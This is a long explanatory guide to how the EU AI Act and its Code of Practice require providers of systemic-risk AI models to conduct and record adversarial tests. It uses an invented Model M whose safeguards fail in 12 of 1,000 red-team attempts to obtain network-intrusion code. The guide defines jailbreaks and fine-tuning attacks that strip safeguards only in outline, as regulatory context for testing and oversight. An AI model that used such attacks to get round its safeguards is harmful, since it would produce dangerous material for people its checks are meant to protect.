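# Documenting adversarial tests of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

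## The documents, who writes them and who reads them

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the Union chose binding rules, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Part of the Act deals with general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Companies that put the most capable of these models on the EU market must conduct and document adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model fail or cause harm. Accounts of those tests can appear in four documents, only one of which the Act requires.

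### Models, systemic risks and adversarial tests

The Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The testing duty applies to the model, which the Act distinguishes from an AI system. The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot with its interface, filters and tools.

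Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the company that trained the model to the companies that build on it. A model that enabled large numbers of unskilled people to mount serious cyber-attacks would plausibly qualify, but a faulty answer from one shop's chatbot would not. The Act's working test is cruder than this definition. It starts with the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), as the European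 Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains.

Much of the practical detail comes from a companion text, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers may sign if they wish. Its Safety and Security Chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four systemic risks that signatories must always examine:

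- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions

Neither the Act's list of definitions nor the Code's glossary defines adversarial testing. The Code does give "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing" as examples of model evaluation, along with question-and-answer sets, benchmarks and human uplift studies (experiments on how much a model improves people's performance at a task). Red teaming is therefore one form of adversarial testing, and the best known. Its testers play the part of an attacker and may try jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. In another form, the fine-tuning attack, the tester trains the model further on a small set of examples to remove its safeguards.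 An adversarial tester looks for the worst case and changes approach after each failed attempt, whereas a benchmark uses the same fixed questions for every model and produces an average score.

### One exercise and its record

An invented case, Model M, shows what such a test produces. Model M has 300 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers used to compute each piece of output. Its provider trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The provider has signed the Code and plans to place the model on the EU market on Monday 1 March 2027. In one red-team exercise, testers make 1,000 attempts to get past the model's safeguards and obtain working code for breaking into a company's network. Twelve attempts succeed, a rate of 1.2 per cent.

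The rate alone tells a reader rather little. If all 12 successes came from one trick of phrasing, a single fix might stop them; if they came from 12 unrelated approaches, the weakness is probably broader. A thousand attempts by novices with an afternoon to spare are also a much weaker test than a thousand by specialists with a month. The value of the figure depends on the record behind it. Most of the particulars that a useful record would hold match what Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to report about their evaluations. For Model M, the record could contain:

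- the risk under test (here cyber offence), the dates, and the version of the model, with its safeguards on or off
- the tasks that the testers set and how they counted an attempt, since a conversation of 20 messages could count as one attempt or as 20
- the scoring rule, for example whether code that needed a small repair counted as a success
- the elicitation, which is the technical work to bring out the model's full abilities, such as extra tools, more computing time or fine-tuning
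- the result, 12 of 1,000, beside the results for other versions and settings
- samples of prompts and responses, with the 12 successes among them
- the testers' access to the model and their other resources

### The people involved

The central party is the provider. The Act defines this as any person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has another party develop it, and releases it on the market under its own name or brand, even if users pay nothing. A company that hires a contractor to train its model is still the provider. Under Article 2 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024), the rules also apply to providers outside the Union as soon as they place a model on the Union market. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time, so the date that counts for Model M is 1 March 2027, regardless of any earlier release in other countries.

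The main official reader is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36, a small group to read technical reports on the most advanced models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, covered independent external evaluations along with safety, security and monitoring after release.

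The Code defines an independent external evaluator as a tester that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control. Being a separate company is not enough; contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should also protect the tester's freedom to report unfavourable findings. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy organisation, considered the Code's duty to use such evaluators in relation to models from eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Its summary also notes exceptions for a model already shown to be comparably safe and for a signatory that cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

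Downstream providers build AI systems on a model, whether their own or another company's. An example is a software firm that sells a legal-research assistant running on Model M. The 12 successful attacks matter to this firm because its product may inherit the weakness. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety and health at work, lists Annex XI as covering technical documentation and Annex XII as covering information for downstream providers. The Act gives the firm the Annex XII information, but the description of adversarial tests belongs to Annex XI. The firm may still learn more by agreement, and the Code's preamble encourages providers and downstream companies to share information relevant to systemic risk, with protection for sensitive material.

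The public, including researchers, journalists and anyone a model's failures might harm, depends on what providers publish. The Code gives these readers no general access to what providers send the AI Office, and the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act apply to that material.

### The four documents

The provider writes every document in the table below, including any that report outside testers' findings. "Signatory" means a provider that has signed the Code's Safety and Security Chapter.

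| Document | Legal basis | Author | Reader | Timing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI of the Act | Provider | AI Office, on request | Provider keeps it up to date; signatories retain the evaluation records for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market | Yes, for every provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Model Report | Commitment 7 of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter | Signatory | AI Office, without a request | By the time the model goes on the market; up to 15 business days later under certain conditions | Only for providers that choose to sign |
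| Public summary | Measure 10.2 of the same chapter | Signatory | Anyone | No fixed date | Only for signatories, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| System card | None in the Act or the Code | Developer, usually the same company as the provider | Customers, researchers, the press and the wider public | Usually at release | No |

For a signatory, the technical file and the Model Report overlap a good deal. The second section of Annex XI, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires a detailed description of measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing" (quoted from Prighter's *Annex XI*). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves this section to Measure 10.1 of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter. Under that measure, signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations,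 including results, ready for the AI Office. Signatories send the Model Report to the AI Office without being asked, and it includes the results that matter for understanding the model's systemic risks.

Model M's exercise could therefore appear in all four documents, in quite different forms. The technical file would hold the methods and results in detail, though the AI Office might never ask to see them. The Model Report would give the result and explain how the provider obtained it. A public summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment and the safeguards, so it could mention red teaming and leave out the figure of 12 in 1,000. The Act and the Code would let the provider print everything or nothing in a system card. Signatories may also be more open than the Code requires. For example, the Code mentions a publicly accessible link as one way of delivering the Model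 Report to the AI Office.

### How the Act, its annexes and the Code relate

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without first being written into national law. Its annexes are part of the regulation, so Annex XI, which Article 53 refers providers to for the contents of the technical file, is as binding as the article itself. The core duty on testing is in Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing".

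The recitals at the front of the Act explain its purpose and help with interpretation, but they create no duties of their own. Recital 114 states that providers should evaluate models, particularly before first placing them on the market, and should test them "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Both this wording and the "and/or" in Annex XI allow a provider to do all the testing itself. Only the Code sets a general expectation that outsiders will take part.

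Article 56 of the Act is the legal basis for the Code. Independent experts drafted it with companies, researchers and other interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code describe its Safety and Security Chapter as "a way of complying with one subset" of the Act's duties on general-purpose AI. Where the Act and the Code's glossary define the same term differently, the Act's definition prevails.

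The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page states that signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance by other methods. It lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

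The protection a signature gives is less clear. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators will assume that adherence to the Code demonstrates compliance with the Act. But the Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The two statements are consistent if the AI Office may abandon the presumption on further evidence, but reading CSET's phrase as a guarantee goes too far. Even if Model M's provider delivered a complete Model Report on time, the AI Office could still conclude that the provider's adversarial testing fell short of Article 55.

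*Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) quotes the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, as saying that many of the law's most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Adversarial testing is undefined, so it too can be interpreted in different ways. A provider that stays outside the Code bears more of this uncertainty itself, because Articles 53 and 55 still bind it and it must find another adequate way to show that it complies. CSET expects the Code to matter even then, because it indicates the depth and rigour that regulators may look for in any alternative.

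## Deciding whether a model is covered

A company can determine whether the testing and documentation duties apply to it by answering four questions in order: whether its model is general-purpose, whether it carries systemic risk, who counts as the provider, and when the model reaches the EU market. Most of the practical answers are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from them takes a risk.

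### Whether the model is general-purpose

The Act's definition depends on how general a model's abilities are, which is hard to measure directly. The European Commission therefore relies on training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

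The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it performs a narrow set of tasks. A model below the compute threshold still meets the definition if it is unusually versatile. Model M is clearly covered because it is a language model trained with 360 times the threshold compute.

### Whether the model carries systemic risk

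Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. For some large language models, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

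The 6 reflects how training works. For each token, a parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training procedure works backwards to correct the error. For Model M the sum is:

6 × (300 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the threshold. The Commission's formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and it counts total parameters. Model M's 300 billion are active parameters. If the model is dense, the two counts are the same. If it uses only some of its parameters for each token, the total is higher, but the active count gives the better estimate because unused parameters add no computation. The Commission allows any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. With that margin, Model M's compute is between about 2.5 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above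 the threshold even at the low end.

The provider can check the result against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average fraction of that speed the chips reached. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, Model M would need about 20 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for six weeks.

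"Cumulative" compute includes the main training run, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider later discarded. The provider may leave out failed experiments, as well as evaluations and red teaming, which measure a model without improving it. In distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "parent" model, the provider may also leave out the parent's training. A capable distilled model could therefore stay below 10^25 FLOP and avoid the presumption. The Act would still cover it if its abilities matched those of the most advanced models, but someone would have to establish that without relying on the compute threshold.

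### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The provider usually knows before the model meets the threshold. Model M would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 5.6 trillion of its 20 trillion tokens, but its provider has to reserve chips and plan the run long before that. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins and to notify based on that estimate, so Model M's notification would be due well before its release on 1 March 2027. The notification should give the compute to two significant figures, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider estimated it.

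A provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. It should submit benchmark results or forecasts, and preferably also details of the model's architecture, data and training. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. Model M's provider, for instance, could not rely on its safeguards having held in 988 of 1,000 attempts. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end only when it tells the provider that it agrees. If the facts behind that decision later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

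The Commission can designate models that the threshold misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It uses criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission has suggested that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The provider of a designated model must comply from the moment it learns of the decision, and can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but did not. In that case, the duties apply from the date the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

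Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it. The compute threshold partly answers this criticism, because a provider can calculate before training starts whether its model will exceed it. The criticism applies better to rebuttal and designation. Both depend on a comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the standard set by those models to rise as capabilities improve. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP could be near the frontier when its provider plans it and some way behind a few years later, while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP unless the Commission changes it.

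### Open licences

Providers of free and open-source models are partly exempt. They do not have to draw up the technical file or the information for downstream providers, and those outside the Union do not have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a provider must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, so a research-only licence does not qualify. The provider must also publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, and charge nothing for it.

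The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission explains the exemption as a concession on transparency, because a developer that publishes its model's parameters and architecture has already disclosed much of what the documents would contain. Publication shows much less about whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, and it may make misuse easier, since anyone who downloads the parameters can try to remove the safeguards with further training. If Model M's provider published everything under an open licence, it would still have to run the adversarial tests and document them.

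### Companies that modify another company's model

The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model it did not train as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Model M, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the legal-research firm that builds on Model M trained it further on a billion tokens of case law, it would use about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a six-thousandth of that amount. The firm would need to train on nearly 7 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

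If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For Model M, this is stricter than the limit based on its actual training compute, so a modifier has reason to ask the original provider for the figure.

A company that crosses the one-third compute threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notification, although its technical documentation need only cover the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as happening "only in exceptional circumstances". However, compute is a rather poor guide to some of the changes that matter most for adversarial testing. A fine-tuning attack changes the risk a great deal and uses almost no compute. The threshold is only indicative, so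 the Commission could still treat someone who modifies a model this way as a provider, but the guidelines give no example of this.

### Internal use, limited release and models withheld from the EU

The duties apply to models on the EU market, but a company might not release its most capable model to ordinary customers. In three situations, it is debatable when, or even whether, a model has been placed on the market. The European Commission addresses all three but insists that each case be assessed individually.

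**Internal use.** A model used only inside the company that developed it can still be covered. The Act refers to supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and the Commission reads this to include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others or that affects the rights of people in the Union. A developer that used Model M only to screen job applicants in Paris would therefore have placed it on the market. Pure research use would not count. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product is a harder case, because the answer depends on how "essential" that work is.

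**Release to a few partners.** The definition of placing on the market sets no minimum number of customers, and the Commission's examples include copying a model onto one customer's own servers. If Model M's provider gave a single German bank commercial access on 1 February 2027, that would probably be the date of placing on the market, four weeks before the public launch. Access for an outside tester seems different because the tester examines the model without using it in a business, but the guidelines do not discuss this case.

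**A model withheld from the EU.** Suppose a developer supplies its model only in the United States, and an American customer builds the model into an app and sells the app in Spain. The Commission considers the model placed on the EU market when the app enters that market. The original developer is the provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the Union, including use inside other companies' products. If it has, the app maker becomes the provider and would have to draw up a technical file on a model whose training and tests it may know little about.

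Some duties also apply before a model is placed on the market. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run and expects the provider to assess and reduce systemic risk from then on.

### Starting dates and the 2026 amendments

The duties apply from the first day on the market to models released on or after 2 August 2025, including Model M. Providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

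The European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and applies the transitional rule to that model for its whole life. On this reading, a version launched in 2026, even under a new brand name, could still have until the later deadline of August 2027 if the provider developed it from a model that was on the market before August 2025.

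In July 2026 the Union amended the Act through a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The best-known change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules are separate from the duties on general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the amendments, counts 11 changes and concludes that "Nothing already in force was rolled back". Articles 53 and 55 had applied for almost a year by then, so on this account the duties to test and document still apply. The wording of the two articles or of Annex XI could still have changed, which providers can check in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act.

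One amendment does affect the Code, by removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act and so give it general validity throughout the Union. The Commission can therefore no longer use this route to extend the Code to companies that refuse to sign. According to Recital 41 of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), legislators removed the power because codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". This contradicts CSET's description of what signatories gain.

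### Signing the Code or proving compliance another way

The European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A provider that has not signed must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares those measures with the Code's. If Model M's provider had not signed, it might have to show, for example, why its own method of eliciting the model's abilities was as good as the one the Code requires. It could also expect more requests for information and for access to the model.

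Since these differences are procedural, a company with its own strong testing programme might face little disadvantage from staying out beyond extra correspondence, but a smaller provider would have to design its own standard and then defend it.

The current list of 21 full signatories is shorter than the first one, which Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on 1 August 2025. The European Commission gives no reason for the difference. The total is a poor guide to how many companies file Model Reports, because the safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, and the list includes many smaller firms, such as Pleias and LINAGORA. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) is more relevant, because it states that "most of the relevant providers"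 have signed.

Meta is the best-known exception. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign and that the United States government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to do so. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are also missing from the list. None of these companies has to submit a Model Report to the AI Office under the Code, but each must test and document any systemic-risk model it places on the EU market.

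xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, credited part of the Code with promoting AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For adversarial testing its position is therefore the same as that of a full signatory. It must find other means of showing that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules, which include the general part of the technical file.

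### The similarly safe or safer test

Signatories can reduce their work on a model that is no riskier than one already accepted. Appendix 2 of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, sets out the comparison. Signatories make it separately for each systemic risk, so a model might pass the comparison for harmful manipulation but fail it for cyber offence.

1. The signatory chooses a safe reference model. This must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report in the AI Office's hands.
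2. It confirms that it knows the reference model well enough. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models. For another company's model, the signatory needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters.
3. It checks that there are no other reasonable grounds to consider the reference model's risk unacceptable.
4. It looks for new dangers. The test fails if the signatory can reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
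5. It runs relevant, light-weight benchmarks on the new model. Every score must be equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although the signatory may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
6. It considers known differences in design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and any other evidence that the new model is materially riskier. Where its information is uncertain, it must leave a wide enough safety margin.

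Suppose Model M is clearly better at finding software flaws than its provider's previous model. Model M then fails at step 5 for cyber offence, unless the provider can show that the improvement adds no material risk. If it fails, the provider must meet the full requirements for cyber offence, even if Model M passes for the other three risks.

A model that passes is free of the following duties:

| Duty | Extent of the release |
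|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent external evaluators before release (Appendix 3.5) | For each risk on which the model passes |
| Access for independent external evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | For each risk on which the model passes |
| A routine update of the Model Report every six months, for the signatory's most capable models (Measure 7.6) | Only if the model passes for every systemic risk identified |
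| Publication of a summarised Model Report (Measure 10.2) | If the model is similarly safe or safer; the measure does not state whether it must pass for every risk |

The signatory must still run its own evaluations, keep the technical file and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its use of the exemption. It must also update the report if something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

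The exemption's weak point is the choice of reference model. A model that was on the market before July 2025 qualifies as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, provided that nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A signatory could therefore skip outside testing of a new model by comparing it with an old one that no outsider had tested either. The benchmark condition limits this, because a model that is materially more capable than its reference will normally fail it. So the exemption is likely to help smaller or later versions of existing models more than it helps the first model to reach a new level of ability.

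## Writing the technical file

A provider whose model carries systemic risk has two overlapping duties to document its tests. Under Article 53(1)(a), the technical file must cover the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". Under Article 55(1)(a), the provider must conduct and document adversarial tests to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Digital Omnibus appears not to have amended Article 53, since the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no amendments.

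Annex XI lists what the file must contain, but its wording on adversarial tests is loose. A provider that wanted to write as little as possible could cite that wording to justify leaving out the most informative parts, such as the 12 successful attacks on Model M.

### The wording of Annex XI

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the annex in its original 2024 wording. Section 1 covers general facts about any general-purpose model, such as its intended tasks, architecture, licence, training data and energy consumption. Model M's provider would enter its parameter count and its 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute here. Providers may adjust the information in Section 1 to the model's "size and risk profile". Section 2, which is only for models with systemic risk, makes no such allowance. It has three points:

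1. A detailed description of the evaluation strategies, "including evaluation results". The strategies must include criteria, metrics and a method for identifying limitations, and the provider may use public protocols or other methods.
2. "Where applicable", a detailed account of the "measures put in place for the purpose of conducting" adversarial tests, which may be "internal and/or external". The same point covers adaptations of the model, such as fine-tuning and alignment (training that brings a model's behaviour closer to what its developer intends).
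3. "Where applicable", a detailed description of the system architecture, explaining how the software components fit together.

Results appear only in point 1, and adversarial testing appears only in point 2. Point 1 clearly covers Model M's score on a fixed set of security questions, and point 2 clearly covers how the provider organised its red team. It is less obvious where the 12 successes belong, or whether the provider has to report them.

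Article 53 requires the file to contain "at a minimum" the information in Annex XI, so a provider that reads the annex narrowly may still have further obligations under the articles. The Commission can also amend Annexes XI and XII to reflect technological developments. It does this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under a power in the Act, so it could clarify the wording without a new law.

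### Whether the description is optional

A provider could argue that "where applicable" leaves the description of adversarial tests to its own judgement. The phrase precedes points 2 and 3 but not point 1, which looks deliberate. The annex is also more specific than Article 55, which requires providers to document the tests but doesn't say in how much detail.

The phrase "where applicable" is better read as depending on the facts, not on the provider's preference. Article 54 uses it this way. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 54.3(a)* page, the EU representative of a foreign provider must verify that the provider has met its duties under Article 53 "and, where applicable, Article 55". Article 55 applies if the model carries systemic risk, and the provider has no choice about this. By the same logic, point 2 of the annex applies whenever there is adversarial testing to describe. There should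 always be such testing for a model with systemic risk, because Article 55 requires it.

This reading does not make the phrase redundant. A developer might release a model straight after pre-training and so have no adaptations, such as alignment or fine-tuning, to describe. Another might use no outside testers.

A provider would also gain little by treating the description as optional. It would still have to document the tests under Article 55 and include the testing process in the file under Article 53. It could claim only that the annex does not require a "detailed" description.

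Commentators generally treat the duty as firm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, omits the qualifier and lists documentation of internal and external adversarial testing as a requirement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also reads Article 55(1)(a) as requiring the tests. Neither paper is a strong authority on the Act's wording, because both cite Article 55(2) for rules it does not contain. The first cites it for the AI Office's right of full access, and the second for the consequences of failing to test. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's page, Article 55(2) covers codes of practice, harmonised standards and other ways of demonstrating compliance.

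### Whether internal testing is enough

On a plain reading, "and/or" lets Model M's provider staff the whole exercise with its own employees and describe only that.

One could argue that a provider shouldn't rely on Annex XI to justify purely internal testing, because the annex governs what the provider documents. Article 55 governs the quality of the testing itself, and requires protocols and tools that reflect "the state of the art". If leading developers come to use outside testers routinely, purely internal testing may no longer meet that standard. The words "as appropriate" in Recital 114, on the European Commission's site, give the argument some support, because they suggest that the right choice depends on the risk. The Code's general expectation of outside testing could also serve as evidence of good practice. Still, the argument would be hard to win, because the legislators could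 easily have required outside testers in Article 55 and did not.

The recital and the annex also differ in that the recital refers to "independent external" testing and the annex only to "external" testing. A contractor whose report the provider can edit or suppress is external but not independent. If Model M's file said only that "an external red team" had tested the model, the AI Office would not know whether the team was independent, so the entry should also describe the team's contract.

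### Whether the file must include findings

"Measures put in place for the purpose of conducting" tests most naturally refers to the testing team, its budget and tools, and the rules it follows, not to the findings that come later. The legislators mentioned results in point 1 but not in point 2, so a provider could describe its red team at length without revealing that any attack succeeded.

That reading of point 2 is probably correct, but the provider must still report its findings. Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to perform model evaluation, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Adversarial testing is therefore a form of evaluation, so point 1 and Article 53(1)(a) both require providers to report the results. The purpose of the duty supports the same conclusion, because a description of the testers' budget is not enough to identify a systemic risk.

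Point 1 is wide enough to include red teaming because it allows "other evaluation methodologies" as well as public protocols. A defender of the narrow view could reply that the reference to public protocols shows point 1 is about benchmarks, and that the annex would hardly need a separate point on adversarial testing if point 1 already covered it. But point 2 still adds the arrangements behind the tests.

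*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026), which compares its own testing scheme with the Act, cites Article 55(1)(a) and Annex XI together for model evaluation and adversarial testing. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes what teams preparing for the Act typically put in a compliance file, including threat models, "red-team plans and runs" and records of remediation. Plans set out the measures, and records of runs contain the findings. The review is weak evidence of what the law requires, because it describes practice and covers AI systems as well as models. But it suggests that practitioners do not expect an auditor to accept a description of the measures alone.

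The required amount of detail is less clear. "The results of its evaluation" could mean one success rate, a breakdown by type of attack, or a full transcript of every successful attempt, and neither article specifies which.

### From Parliament's draft to the final Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate duties for large general-purpose models. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), two committees of the European Parliament agreed on 11 May 2023 to add some for what they called foundation models. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* reports that the duties were in a new Article 28b and that Parliament did not class foundation models as high-risk by default. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose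 AI* explains that Parliament also planned to make providers register the models in an EU database, with an annex listing the information they had to supply.

The EU institutions then negotiated from three texts: the Commission's proposal, the version the Council of member-state governments approved in December 2022, and Parliament's amendments of June 2023. Articles 4a to 4c of the Council's version proposed rules for general-purpose AI systems. Microsoft (2023) urged the negotiators to delete those articles, keep Parliament's concept of foundation models but define it more narrowly, and make the requirements in Article 28b more feasible for providers.

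The final Act uses the Council's term, "general-purpose AI", but follows Parliament in regulating the model separately from the products built on it. Article 53 sets out the duties for general-purpose models in general, and Article 55 sets out those for models with systemic risk. Neither article requires a provider to enter information about its tests in a database. This history explains the structure of the rules but not the meaning of "where applicable" or "measures", so providers must interpret those words from the text and its purpose.

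### What signatories must keep

Signing the Code removes most of the ambiguity. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) leaves Section 2 of Annex XI to Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security Chapter. In that measure, Samwald and colleagues list four detailed descriptions that signatories must keep up to date. These descriptions correspond to Section 2 as follows.

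| Annex XI, Section 2 | Measure 10.1 |
|---|---|
| Evaluation strategies and results | Model evaluations under the chapter, "including their results and strategies" |
| Where applicable, measures for adversarial testing | No separate item; the description of evaluations covers them |
| Where applicable, alignment, fine-tuning and other adaptations | No separate item; safety mitigations cover some of them |
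| Where applicable, system architecture | The model's architecture, and its integration into AI systems as far as the signatory knows |

Measure 10.1 explicitly requires results, without the qualifier "where applicable". Because the Code counts red teaming as a form of model evaluation, Model M's provider must record the 12 successes. It must also record more than a list of strategies and results, since the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum.

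Signatories must also keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing particular methods. They may keep this material in their ordinary records and compile it only when the AI Office asks. If managers at Model M's provider met to decide whether a success rate of 1.2 per cent was acceptable, the minutes of that meeting would be part of this material.

The ten-year retention period runs from the date the model goes on the market, so the provider must keep Model M's documentation until at least 1 March 2037. For the general part of the file, Oliver and Bommasani also require signatories to keep earlier versions and protect them from unintended changes. A careful provider would do the same for its test records, so that a corrected success rate does not overwrite the original.

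Measure 10.1 covers evaluations under the safety chapter, which concerns systemic risks. It might not cover a red-team exercise on a smaller problem, such as false statements about private individuals. Article 53(1)(a) refers to the model's testing process without this limit, so it is safer to include such an exercise in the technical file too.

Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised European standard is published. Complying with such a standard gives them a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers, which the article does not grant for following the Code.

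### What downstream companies receive

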